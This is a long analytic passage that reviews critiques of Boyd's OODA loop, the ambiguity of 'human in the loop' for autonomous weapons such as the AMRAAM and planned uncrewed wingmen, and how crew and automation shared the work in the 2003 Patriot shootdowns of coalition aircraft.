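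Storr's figures count against the idea that a division does one thing at a time, but they don't show that there is no loop. A thermostat keeps reading the temperature while the boiler is running, and it is still a loop. A division's staff can plan tomorrow's operation while the troops carry out today's, so the division may begin something new every few hours even though each planned operation rests on information that is a day old. How often a force acts is different from how old its information is when it acts, and people who promise to "shorten the loop" often don't say which they mean.

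Divisions in Storr's examples also reacted to fresh events in much less than 36 hours, so they must have sometimes acted without full planning. Boyd's sketch allows for this with the arrow from orientation to action. Beakley makes a similar point in *Beakley on Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*. Forty seconds is a very long time in an air fight, so pilots rely on orientation they have already developed through long training among highly competitive colleagues. This answers Storr by accepting his point that nobody in a dogfight works through four steps.

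Richards also agrees with Storr about the circle. He adds that guerrillas often slow a war down to their own advantage, and that car designers have finished sooner by delaying decisions, because they did not have to revise them later. He also notes that Boyd wanted irregular action, which is awkward to produce by going round a circle because one would have to go fast, then slowly, then very fast.

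But Richards thinks none of this applies to Boyd. He says that Boyd never put the loop Storr describes into any of his works, and never described it as a sequential process in any of his presentations on strategy. Richards's own evidence shows that the second claim is wrong. Later on the same page of the article, he writes that Boyd would informally describe the loop in his briefings very much like the simple circle. According to his website, Slightly East of New, Boyd was still describing "a linear observe-then-orient-then-decide-then-act process" in 1989. According to another post there, *The OODA Loop and Lean*, Richards drew the loop as four words in a cycle for a briefing at the aircraft company Lockheed that year, and credited it to "Patterns of Conflict". In *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), Richards acknowledged that the circle is "in a sense, built into" Boyd's 1976 essay.

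Storr was therefore attacking a version of the loop that Boyd had taught, his closest followers had drawn and the Marines had printed. Richards is right that the 1995 sketch is better, but it came too late to protect the earlier version from criticism, and the Marines did not use it when they revised their manual. They cited a set of Boyd's lecture notes from August 1987 as their source for the loop.

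Richards also claims that Boyd never said going through the loop more quickly gave a decisive advantage. *The OODA Loop, Pt. 2* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2013) begins with Boyd's slide recommending a faster tempo. Boyd plainly did want to be faster, though he thought getting inside the opponent's cycle was better still. Osinga, in passages collected in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), says that relative tempo or a varied rhythm is what counts, and that the narrow idea of a rapid loop fits Boyd's method only at the tactical level or in the most simplified way.

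Spinney tried to explain the better approach with an example, also on Slightly East of New. Of two opponents, A and B, B normally has the faster loop. A plans to attack at one place, spends months persuading B that the attack will come at another, and can check whether B believes it. When the attack comes, B moves quickly in the wrong direction, discovers the mistake and panics. Spinney says Boyd would call A's loop the quicker one, because A controlled the pace and shape of events.

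Spinney had in mind the Normandy landings of June 1944, when the Allies used a phantom army to make the Germans expect an invasion at Calais. Larry Kummer, the editor of another military website, replied that there is little evidence the deception affected German deployments much. He thought Hitler's bizarre command arrangements mattered more. The generals needed Hitler's permission to move their tanks, but the request did not reach him until about noon, and he agreed some time that afternoon. If Kummer is right, the Germans lost those hours waiting for approval, which the plain circle can explain as a delay at "decide". Spinney's explanation requires Boyd's fuller theory. Saying that the Allies were "inside the German loop" fits both accounts, so it does not help us choose between them.

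### Delays, mud and other people

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer wanted to repair the loop rather than get rid of it. In *The Dynamic OODA Loop* (2005), he objected that it leaves out the effects a commander is trying to produce and the delays before they appear. A pilot who pulls the stick feels the aircraft turn almost at once, but a commander who orders a company to block a road has to wait for the order to arrive, the company to drive there, and somebody to report whether the road is blocked.

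Suppose the commander takes five minutes to decide, the company takes forty to get into position, and the report takes another twenty. The whole loop takes 65 minutes, and a computer that halved the decision time would save two and a half minutes.

Deciding faster might also do harm. People in an unfamiliar shower often scald themselves because they turn the tap towards hot, feel no change, and turn it further before the hot water arrives. If the commander in this example issues a new order every five minutes, there will be a dozen more before the first report comes back, and several of them will correct a problem that the first had already solved. Boyd's 1995 sketch doesn't guard against this mistake, because it has feedback lines but doesn't show that one may take a second and another a week.

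Kratman makes much the same complaint, arguing that a pilot is a bad analogy for an army. A pilot's hand moves when he wants it to, but a corps commander has to rely on frightened troops, officers who are afraid of a bad report, and supply trucks that get stuck in mud. A pilot can usually see the enemy, but on the ground that has been rare. A duellist who loses a hand loses the fight, though the hand is less than one per cent of his body, while a general who loses one per cent of a corps asks for replacements and carries on. So a confusing blow that would finish a pilot may hardly slow an army. Boyd's work on command partly answers this complaint, because it is largely about getting many people to move together without detailed orders, but it doesn't deal with physical obstacles such as mud.

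### Goals and the plan

Bryant objects that the loop leaves out people's goals. Someone who follows it waits for events and responds to them. The loop also gives no basis for choosing what to observe, which matters when modern sensors supply far more information than a staff can look at.

Bryant, following a colleague called Giffin, thinks the OODA loop implicitly assumes that observation is unbiased. He illustrates the problem with four philosophers on a train to Glasgow who see a white sheep. The first concludes that Scottish sheep are white, the second that at least one is, and the third that at least one is white on one side. The fourth will say only that they have had a certain perception. A commander who tried to observe without any prior ideas would end up like the fourth philosopher, because interpreting facts requires prior ideas.

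The steps in his replacement are critique, explore, compare and adapt, and they start from a plan. The commander and staff keep one picture of how the operation is supposed to go and another of how things actually are. Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river by a certain bridge at dawn. The staff critique the plan by asking what would make it fail, and the obvious answer is a bridge too weak for tanks. They explore by sending engineers to look at the bridge, while also watching for anything they had not thought of. The engineers find a cracked span. The staff compare the two pictures and see that the plan no longer fits the situation. They can then adapt by ignoring the problem if it turns out to be minor, finding another way across, or giving up the crossing and choosing a different goal.

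Bryant repeated the proposal in a journal article, *Rethinking OODA* (2006). He says the OODA loop is out of date because psychology has advanced since the 1950s, which he takes to be when Boyd devised it, but Boyd himself traced it to work in the 1970s. Bryant's objection that the loop assumes unbiased observation is also unfair to Boyd's sketch, in which orientation guides what people look at.

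The objection about goals is stronger. None of the five elements that Boyd put inside orientation is an aim or a plan. Boyd cared about aims, as his admiration for the German contract between superior and subordinate shows, but he left them out of the drawing. This matters in practice to anyone who has to approve someone else's action, because an officer with Bryant's two pictures knows to ask about the bridge, while one who has only been told to observe, orient and decide does not. Still, Bryant argues from psychological theory and did not test the two loops on staff officers to see which worked better.

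### When nobody knows what will work

In *Goodbye, OODA Loop* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), retired colonels Kevin Benson and Steven Rotkoff blamed the loop for some of the US Army's mistakes during its eight years in Iraq. Their argument depends on a distinction between complicated and complex problems. Crossing a minefield under fire is complicated. It is very hard, but physics governs it, so a staff can work out how much smoke, artillery and explosive it needs. Setting up a government in a foreign country is complex because everyone in the area can affect the outcome, and any of them may do something unexpected.

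Benson and Rotkoff use unemployment in Iraq as their example. In late 2003 American officers observed that many Sunni men were out of work and that the insurgency recruited from the same group. They oriented themselves by recognising that the coalition had put these men out of work when it disbanded the army and dismissed members of the Baath party. They decided on public works, and acted by spending huge sums on projects that did little to improve the infrastructure or weaken the insurgency. According to Benson and Rotkoff, the Sons of Iraq and the awakening councils were what eventually helped, and these gave the men dignity and honour as well as jobs.

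They argue that in a complex situation nobody knows what will happen until somebody acts. People must therefore drop the OODA loop and instead act first, observe, and act again, without ever deciding that they know enough. They also want "red teams", groups inside a staff whose job is to disagree with it. A red team might imagine that the plan has already failed and work out how. Staff officers used this method on the order for handing operations over to the Iraqis and withdrawing American forces.

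Acting, observing and acting again is still a loop, with a different starting point. Two months later, Dave Lyle, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, replied in Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* (2011) that the colonels had the wrong picture of the loop. In Boyd's own diagram, an action can test something one doesn't understand, and a red team fits into orientation, where people pull old ideas apart. Lyle acknowledged that the diagram's steps are "indeed sequential and circular", but wrote that the feedback lets them all run at once.

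Lyle's reply seems right about the diagram, but it does not disprove the story about Iraq. The officers there went through all four steps, and they could have observed that the projects were not working and changed their minds. Benson and Rotkoff say the theory was hard to abandon once it had become dominant. That is a failure of orientation, which Boyd had described in 1976. The circle did not cause this failure, but it gave no one a reason to look for it. The colonels also do not address a danger in their own advice. A scientist whose hypothesis proves false has lost some time, but people may die when an army acts in order to learn.

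Lyle agreed with them on a more important point. He wrote that large parts of the American defence community had become obsessed with running their own loop faster and making the enemy collapse. That is sensible in a firefight, but it does not produce a lasting peace, which requires two societies to adapt to each other over years. Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, says that faith in the loop limits people to aiming for speed, which is only one component of strategy. Greenwood and Hoffman, who admire Boyd, have proposed a version for senior headquarters with the steps discover, design, decide, and disseminate and monitor. They left out "act" because a senior headquarters mostly doesn't act itself, but gives directions and then tries to find out whether they are working.

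The Australian Army Research Centre's *OODA versus ASDA* offers a different defence of the loop by claiming less for it. It compares OODA with an Australian rival (act, sense, decide, adapt) and argues that both are metaphors whose strength is their simplicity, and that neither is an accurate account of command. This is a reasonable way to use the loop in a classroom, but it gives up the claim that the faster side's advantage grows with each cycle, since a metaphor cannot be used to measure how large an advantage is or whether it is growing.

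### Is the history sound?

Boyd supported that claim with two and a half thousand years of battles as well as with dogfights. Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) attacks this historical evidence. Robinson argues that Boyd and Lind built manoeuvre warfare, which seeks to disrupt an enemy rather than grind him down, on unreliable accounts of the past. One of his main examples is the British writer Basil Liddell Hart. After the Second World War, Liddell Hart reinterpreted his earlier theories, which had favoured defence, to include the blitzkrieg and make himself look more important. Robinson also blames manoeuvre warfare for disastrous decisions in Iraq and Afghanistan.

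Greenwood and Hoffman call this critique "facile and hyperbolic", but concede that Boyd was not a professional historian and that his choice of cases shows some bias. Their argument is stronger on Iraq and Afghanistan, since those decisions had many causes besides a theory of tactics. Robinson's method is also weak because he counts any operation aimed at destroying the enemy's force as attrition, however the attacker went about it, which makes examples of successful manoeuvre hard to find. But his point about sources does not depend on this classification. If generals or their admirers embellished the accounts of their battles, a theorist who relies on those accounts will conclude that quick and clever commanders win.

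Lind's handbook uses eight battles and campaigns to support the theory, and Kratman checks the first, Leuctra in 371 BC, where the Thebans under Epaminondas beat Sparta. Epaminondas drew up his left wing fifty ranks deep, held back his centre and right, and crushed the best Spartan troops before the rest of his line had to fight. Kratman points out that men cannot march in a block like that without practice, so Epaminondas must have settled the formation beforehand. The last decision on the field was probably an order to advance. If so, the Thebans won with a better plan, and neither side went through an OODA loop during the battle.

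If Epaminondas got inside the Spartans' loop before the battle, as Boyd might well have argued, he did so with something they did not expect and could not adjust to in time. That would make Leuctra evidence for surprise, not for completing cycles faster. Richards begins his 2020 article with a finding by the political scientist Stephen Biddle that since 1900 the larger force has won only about 60 per cent of the time, and the more technologically advanced force about half. Other causes of victory could therefore matter a good deal, including tempo, training, terrain or a good plan. Finding out how much tempo contributes would require measuring how quickly both sides decided in many battles, including those that the faster side lost. Boyd's briefings contain no such data, and the Marines cited nothing else for their claim that the advantage grows.

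## A missile and a drone wingman: which loop is the human in?

Officials who promise a human in the loop seldom say which loop they mean. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and pilot with a doctorate in philosophy, was the first chief responsible AI ethics officer of the Department of the Air Force. He has heard officials at many events tell worried audiences that Pentagon policy will always require a human in the loop. In November 2024 he wrote in the magazine Providence that this is not the policy and never has been. The only mention of a human in the loop he found in the Pentagon's strategy and policy concerned nuclear weapons. He also thought the promise was ambiguous, and used a missile that entered service in 1991 as an example.

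### The missile

The missile is the AMRAAM, or advanced medium-range air-to-air missile. An American fighter pilot using it first sees a "track" on the aircraft's radar, which is an object the radar is following. The pilot works out by various means that the track is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best course to hit it.

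Chapa says that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. With the same missile and the same pilot, the pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to target a particular track and release the missile, but not if it covers only the interception.

An engineer would recognise the interception as a control loop, like a thermostat's. The radar measures where the target is, the missile turns, and the next measurement shows the effect of the turn. The pilot's decision to launch is part of a loop only if the pilot then checks the aircraft's radar, sees that the target is still flying, and fires again. So there are two real loops. The missile's loop repeats many times during its last seconds of flight, with nobody in it. The other goes through the pilot and may run only once or twice.

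A defender of the phrase could reply that hardly anyone worries about who steers a missile. Human Rights Watch's definitions are about selecting targets and delivering force, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. The AMRAAM is an easy case by either standard, because the pilot selects the target. This reply seems right, so Chapa's example shows that people use the phrase carelessly, not that nobody can define it.

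But even "selecting" a target has two parts. The pilot picks a track on one radar, and the missile has to find the same object with its own. If a second aircraft has flown into the area the missile is searching in the meantime, the missile might home in on the wrong one.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, imagines a weapon that does much more of the target selection itself. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches a next-generation missile in a place where communications don't work. The missile searches for a target with computer vision and steers towards whatever it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that an accountable person has made a decision, just as with today's AMRAAM, and that the difference is a smarter seeker (the part of a missile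 that finds the target).

He is right that somebody is accountable in both cases, but the difference is bigger than he suggests if the operator launches without picking out a particular aircraft. The AMRAAM's pilot has looked at one track and judged it hostile, while the other operator knows only what kind of object the missile will search for. A loop drawn around the launch includes both of them.

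### The wingman

The US Air Force is also developing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or "loyal wingman", an uncrewed jet that would fly alongside crewed fighters. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* describes two candidates, General Atomics' Gambit and Anduril's Fury. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the pilot of the crewed aircraft would be "essentially calling plays" for a formation of uncrewed ones. The metaphor comes from American football, where a coach chooses a rehearsed move and the players carry it out.

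DiNapoli, who quotes Kendall, asks whether calling plays puts the pilot in the loop. Few people would say a coach takes part in a play just because he called it, which may suggest that the pilot is on the loop instead. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. So the same pilot, doing the same job, could have any of the three labels. DiNapoli also asks about a wingman that temporarily leaves its mission to deal with an imminent threat to the crewed aircraft. The pilot did not order that response, although engineers or commanders may have approved it months before.

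Whether the pilot makes the decision to attack depends on the play. "Search that area and report what you find" leaves that decision with the pilot, but "attack any bomber you find there" does not. Horowitz describes two generations of the aircraft that differ in this way. In the generation now in development, the aircraft do much of their own flying, while a pilot flying with them oversees the use of force. In an imagined second generation, a commander sends the aircraft out with authority to attack enemy bombers, and they launch missiles as soon as they identify one.

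| Task | First generation | Imagined second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising the mission | Commander | Commander |
| Flying the aircraft | Mostly the machine | Machine |
| Choosing which aircraft to attack | Pilot oversees | Machine |
| Launching the missile | Pilot oversees | Machine |
| Steering a missile like the AMRAAM to its target | Machine | Machine |

Each row could be called "the loop". A person is in the top row's loop in both generations and in the bottom row's loop in neither, so an official could truthfully describe either aircraft as having a human in the loop or as having none. The change that would worry most people is in the rows for choosing and launching, where "oversees" could mean that the pilot approves each launch (in the loop) or can only stop one (on the loop).

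A person's position relative to the loop can also change during a fight. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. Normally a person controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster. By choosing to switch, the operator moves from being in the loop to being, at most, on it.

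### Starting with the machine's task

Chapa thinks the loop metaphor has a more fundamental problem than ambiguity. People who describe a person's place in a machine's control loop assume the machine already has a task and fit the person around it. Chapa wants them to define the person's task first and then ask where a machine could help, because war is a human endeavour.

Where designers start could affect how they design the wingman. If they start with an aircraft that can find and attack bombers, the obvious place for a person is at the end, with a button that permits the launch. If they start with the pilot, who has to get a group of aircraft to a target and back and cannot watch the whole sky while doing it, they might have the wingman watch the part the pilot can't see and report what is there. Both approaches could produce the same aircraft, but designers who start with the aircraft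 might never ask what the pilot needs to know.

The history of the phrase counts against part of this argument. In 1965 Pedelty used "human in the loop" about engineers who started from the human's task, so people can use the phrase without putting the machine first. Chapa's advice to designers is still good.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has tried to fix the wording by reversing it, so that people are at the centre and computers are "in the loop". Wilson and colleagues reject this too, arguing that it keeps the idea of a loop and still reduces the many ways people and machines can work together to movement along a single line.

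Chapa has used a loop himself. Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa* lists a 2021 book chapter in which he and three co-authors used Boyd's OODA loop to explore how people and hardware can share tactical work. This is probably the longer version of his argument that he mentions in his article. Boyd's loop at least has named parts, which makes it an obvious candidate for specifying exactly where the human is.

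### Is "the loop" the OODA loop?

Marra and McNeil tried to rescue the phrase in this way in 2013. They wrote that when commentators argue about whether drones leave people in, on or out of the loop, "it is the OODA Loop they are talking about". They gave little evidence for this, citing two works with "out of the loop" in their titles and the Air Force's 2009 flight plan for unmanned aircraft. The flight plan mentions both the OODA loop and humans "on the loop", 25 pages apart, but this does not show that its writers thought the loops were the same.

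The claim is historically wrong. Pedelty wrote about a human in the loop in 1965, about ten years before Boyd settled on his four steps. Marra and McNeil are also unreliable on Boyd's history. They describe American F-18s fighting Soviet "MiG-5s" over Korea, but the F-18 first flew in 1978, and Boyd's example was the F-86 against the MiG-15.

The claim is partly right about how people talk now. DiNapoli notes that the engineering use is older, but cites recent articles that recommend keeping a human in "the OODA loop". INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* (2026) draws a cycle in which machines observe, orient and act while people work in between, and proposes moving the person above the whole cycle to supervise it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that adversaries may "close the loop entirely" by letting a machine observe, orient,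 decide and act without a human gate. An engineer would find that wording odd, because a person working a boiler by hand closes the loop just as a thermostat does.

With a control loop, one can ask whether the signal passes through a person, but an OODA loop belongs to somebody, such as a pilot, an enemy or a whole headquarters. A pilot cannot be out of his own OODA loop while he is awake, so "the human is out of the OODA loop" makes sense only if the loop belongs to a machine, or to a team that includes one. A machine's OODA loop is also much simpler than the one Boyd described. Marra and McNeil use "orient" to mean turning raw data into conclusions, whereas Boyd meant culture, experience and the ability to break up one's own ideas. An AMRAAM in flight has nothing like that, so it cannot come to doubt that its target is hostile.

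The thinner version of the loop can still be useful. Marra and McNeil imagine a robot called Hal that meets a boulder in the road. Hal has to detect the boulder, work out that it is too heavy to push and that there is open ground to the left, choose to go left, and move. A robot may be good at one of these steps and bad at another, so it may need a person only at some of them. In a shorter version of the article from 2012, Marra and McNeil wrote that because a machine may go through the loop hundreds or thousands of times in one mission, it is too simple to call people "in" or "out" of it.

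They therefore propose separate rules for separate loops. The law could let a drone complete a loop by itself when the loop ends in flying through empty air, but require a person's approval when it ends in firing a missile. It could also set rules for a single step, for example by requiring a drone to observe for longer, or with more kinds of sensor, if its first scan suggests children may be present.

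Marra and McNeil describe a machine's autonomy using three measures taken from engineers at Draper Laboratory: how often an operator has to interact with the machine, how much uncertainty in its surroundings it can tolerate, and how assertive it is, meaning how far it can change its plan without asking. Suppose Hal normally considers only actions with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, and the only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. An unassertive Hal stops and calls for help, while an assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps.

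They use the Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1991 Gulf War to show why one measure is not enough. Once launched, it needed almost nothing from its operator, so it looks highly autonomous by the first measure. But it could fly only over ground that people had already mapped for it, and could not change its target or react to changes around it.

The measures also distinguish the two weapons in Chapa's and DiNapoli's examples. An AMRAAM and Horowitz's second-generation wingman would both need few commands after launch, but the AMRAAM has a narrow job in a fairly simple environment, and it can change course but not its purpose. The wingman would have to cope with weather, enemy fighters and unfamiliar aircraft, and it would decide which bombers to attack and when. Knowing only that a person launched each weapon would not reveal this difference. None of the measures depends on the OODA loop, though,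 so their usefulness is no reason to think that "the loop" means Boyd's.

### What DiNapoli adds

Two of DiNapoli's four objections to the phrase develop Chapa's. He agrees that people can draw the loop almost anywhere, and adds the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects something ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. DiNapoli expects the problem to get worse as militaries replace single-purpose tools with general-purpose AI, because it will be harder to say which of the AI's activities is the relevant loop. He also shares Chapa's view that the phrase makes people describe themselves by their position relative to a machine.

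Another objection is that the phrase sets no minimum standard for what the person does. His example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects and tracks incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and fires hundreds of bullets at them. An operator certifies the target, usually very quickly. A former operator said that the person just presses a button to authorise the weapon, and that this begins to reach the limits of how fast people can react. By Human Rights Watch's definition, an operator is in the loop if the gun needs their button press to fire, even if they have no time to deliberate. A hasty press matters less when the target is a mortar round than when it is an aircraft with people in it, so a few seconds might be acceptable for C-RAM but not for a wingman.

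DiNapoli supports this objection by citing the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that a person in the loop might have. For instance, the person might correct the machine's errors, slow it down, take the blame when it fails, or be there to preserve a human job. Someone who is there only to preserve a job is as much in the loop as someone who corrects errors. This seems to be DiNapoli's strongest objection, because it applies even when everyone agrees which loop they mean.

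He also objects that the phrase draws attention to the person operating a system and away from those who designed and tested it. When something goes wrong, investigators tend to blame the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. DiNapoli's example is the collision of a US Navy destroyer whose controls confused its crew.

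This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about drawing the loop. If people can draw it anywhere, they can draw it widely enough to include the designers. DiNapoli can answer that they rarely do, which is plausible, but then his objection is only to how people usually draw the loop. He also goes too far when he writes that the loop "exists nowhere" in Pentagon policy. He cites Chapa's September 2024 essay, *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*, but by November Chapa had noted the exception for nuclear weapons. DiNapoli would replace the phrase with a standard of meaningful human control over the whole system of people and machines.

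### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues go further than Chapa or DiNapoli. They think most AI decision systems have no loop for a person to be in, because these systems lack the feedback that makes a thermostat a loop. Systems that keep learning from people's corrections do have a loop, they say, but its purpose is to train the machine, not to oversee it.

This argument doesn't fit the missile or the wingman, because the AMRAAM's radar detects the effect of every turn the missile makes, and a wingman's sensors could show whether a missile it fired had hit. The argument fits better with software that only recommends targets.

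Wilson and colleagues worry that the phrase "human in the loop" permits "humanwashing", which means mentioning a human to make an AI system look safe without explaining what the human does. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. They point to a motive in civilian law. European data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, and a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore avoid some duties by having a person somewhere in the process. A military official who says "human in the loop" to calm an audience has a different motive, but may also leave out what the human does.

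A charge of humanwashing can be valid whether or not the system has a loop. An operator may approve everything without looking even though the weapon contains a working control loop, and a careful reviewer may stop bad decisions in a system with no return path. Wilson and colleagues end their paper with a better test, which is to ask what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. They do not apply this test to a set of real systems, so they show that the phrase "human in the loop" can mislead, but not how often it does.

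### Saying which loop

The obvious reply to these critics is to specify which loop one means, and Marra and McNeil make it themselves. They would replace the question of whether a human is in the loop with three others: which loop matters, which of its stages matter, and how much freedom the machine should have to complete it alone.

In February 2024 a Pentagon officer, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer, distinguished "human-is-the-loop" work, in which people do every step themselves, from "human-in-the-loop" work, in which machines do some of the steps. The Washington Times (2024) illustrated the second kind with Israel's Iron Dome, which detects a rocket, predicts its path and lets a person decide whether to launch an interceptor. A reader learns from this that the machine does not launch by itself, but not how long the person has to decide or what the person can see. A short description of C-RAM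 would sound much the same and leave out the same details.

Adding more labels has not solved the problem. A British training card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, made with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, lists six positions for a person: in, on, over, beside, out of or "after" the loop, which means reviewing what happened later. The card defines "in the loop" as human input at every stage. Yet it repeats Chapa's missile example and counts a pilot who decides to launch an AMRAAM as in the loop, although the missile completes the last stage without human input. According to the card, none of these terms has a clear meaning until somebody defines the loop.

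The phrase "human in the loop" may not be needed once someone has defined it. "The pilot looks at each track and approves each missile" is a clear promise without the word "loop". Horowitz reaches this conclusion and suggests that officials talk about human judgment and responsibility instead. One of his reasons, which DiNapoli does not share, is that he thinks the supposed requirement for a human in the loop is holding back autonomous weapons that the United States needs. People who want tighter limits on such weapons might prefer to keep the phrase for the same reason.

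James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest US military appeals court, gives a different reply in *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020), which DiNapoli quotes. Baker holds that a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. Horowitz comes close to this when he says that a person always authorises the use of force at the level of a whole operation. Both are useful reminders that engineers and commanders can be responsible for what a weapon does. But if a human is always in the loop, a promise to keep one there rules nothing out. A commander who sent a second-generation wingman to hunt bombers would have kept the promise in Baker's sense, though most people who heard the promise would probably have imagined somebody approving each missile.

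## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: dividing work between crew and machine

A person who approves each missile launch can still approve a mistaken one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The fullest official reports are classified, but public summaries and the work of Army psychologist John Hawley show in some detail what the crews and the machine each did.

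A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van in which two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer tracks each object the radar detects, classifies it and displays it as a symbol. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only after a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop, but does not improve the computer's ability to identify objects.

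### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when the missile hit. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, was coming straight at them. Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but it got no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

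The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and its lack of response to identification signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

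The Tornado did not answer for a separate reason: its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power with no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check an encrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry also counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power presumably could not have answered in either mode.

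The crew could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds, but mentions this in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The British figure seems more reliable because the inquiry had witness statements. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice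 in spotting false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and codes.

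According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, which puts them in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition. Hawley implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode, which would put the crew on the loop. The public record does not show which mode this battery was using. The defence analyst John Pike told MIT Technology Review that the unclassified findings were "pretty vague". In either mode, the crew would have had the same symbol, training and minute to decide, all of which made firing more likely.

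### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had the launchers put on standby. Nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready", so a person was nominally back in the loop.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier from central Iraq when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could produce these "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. A diagram by Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how one radar can pick up the echo of another's pulse, which arrives at a slightly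 different time from its own. Each microsecond of error moves the apparent object about 150 metres, so the radar plots an object where there is none.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted the batteries to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself. As the missile approached the supposed target, it switched on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile but detected the F/A-18.

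Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook it for a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident", and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

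In both accounts, an order came from headquarters before the launch, but the accounts differ on what it meant. The director chose to attack in Central Command's account, but set off an attack by accident in Hawley's. Hawley's account is more detailed, and his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, though he published it nearly 14 years after the event. If he is right, adding a step that only a person could take did not add a human decision to fire, because the person who took that step thought it was something else.

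The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed to the operators. If the ghost came from two radars following one aircraft, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any punishment.

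Other crews had seen false tracks too. The AI Incident Database reproduces the account of a reporter named Riggs, who was in a command post where everyone was staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The technician was outside the chain of approval but apparently knew something that the people in it did not.

### Tasks the designers left over

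One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could operate with almost no human control because the alternative was nuclear destruction and few friendly objects would be in the way. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

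In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Patriot had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, which left people too little time to handle every step, so the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper that later became *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

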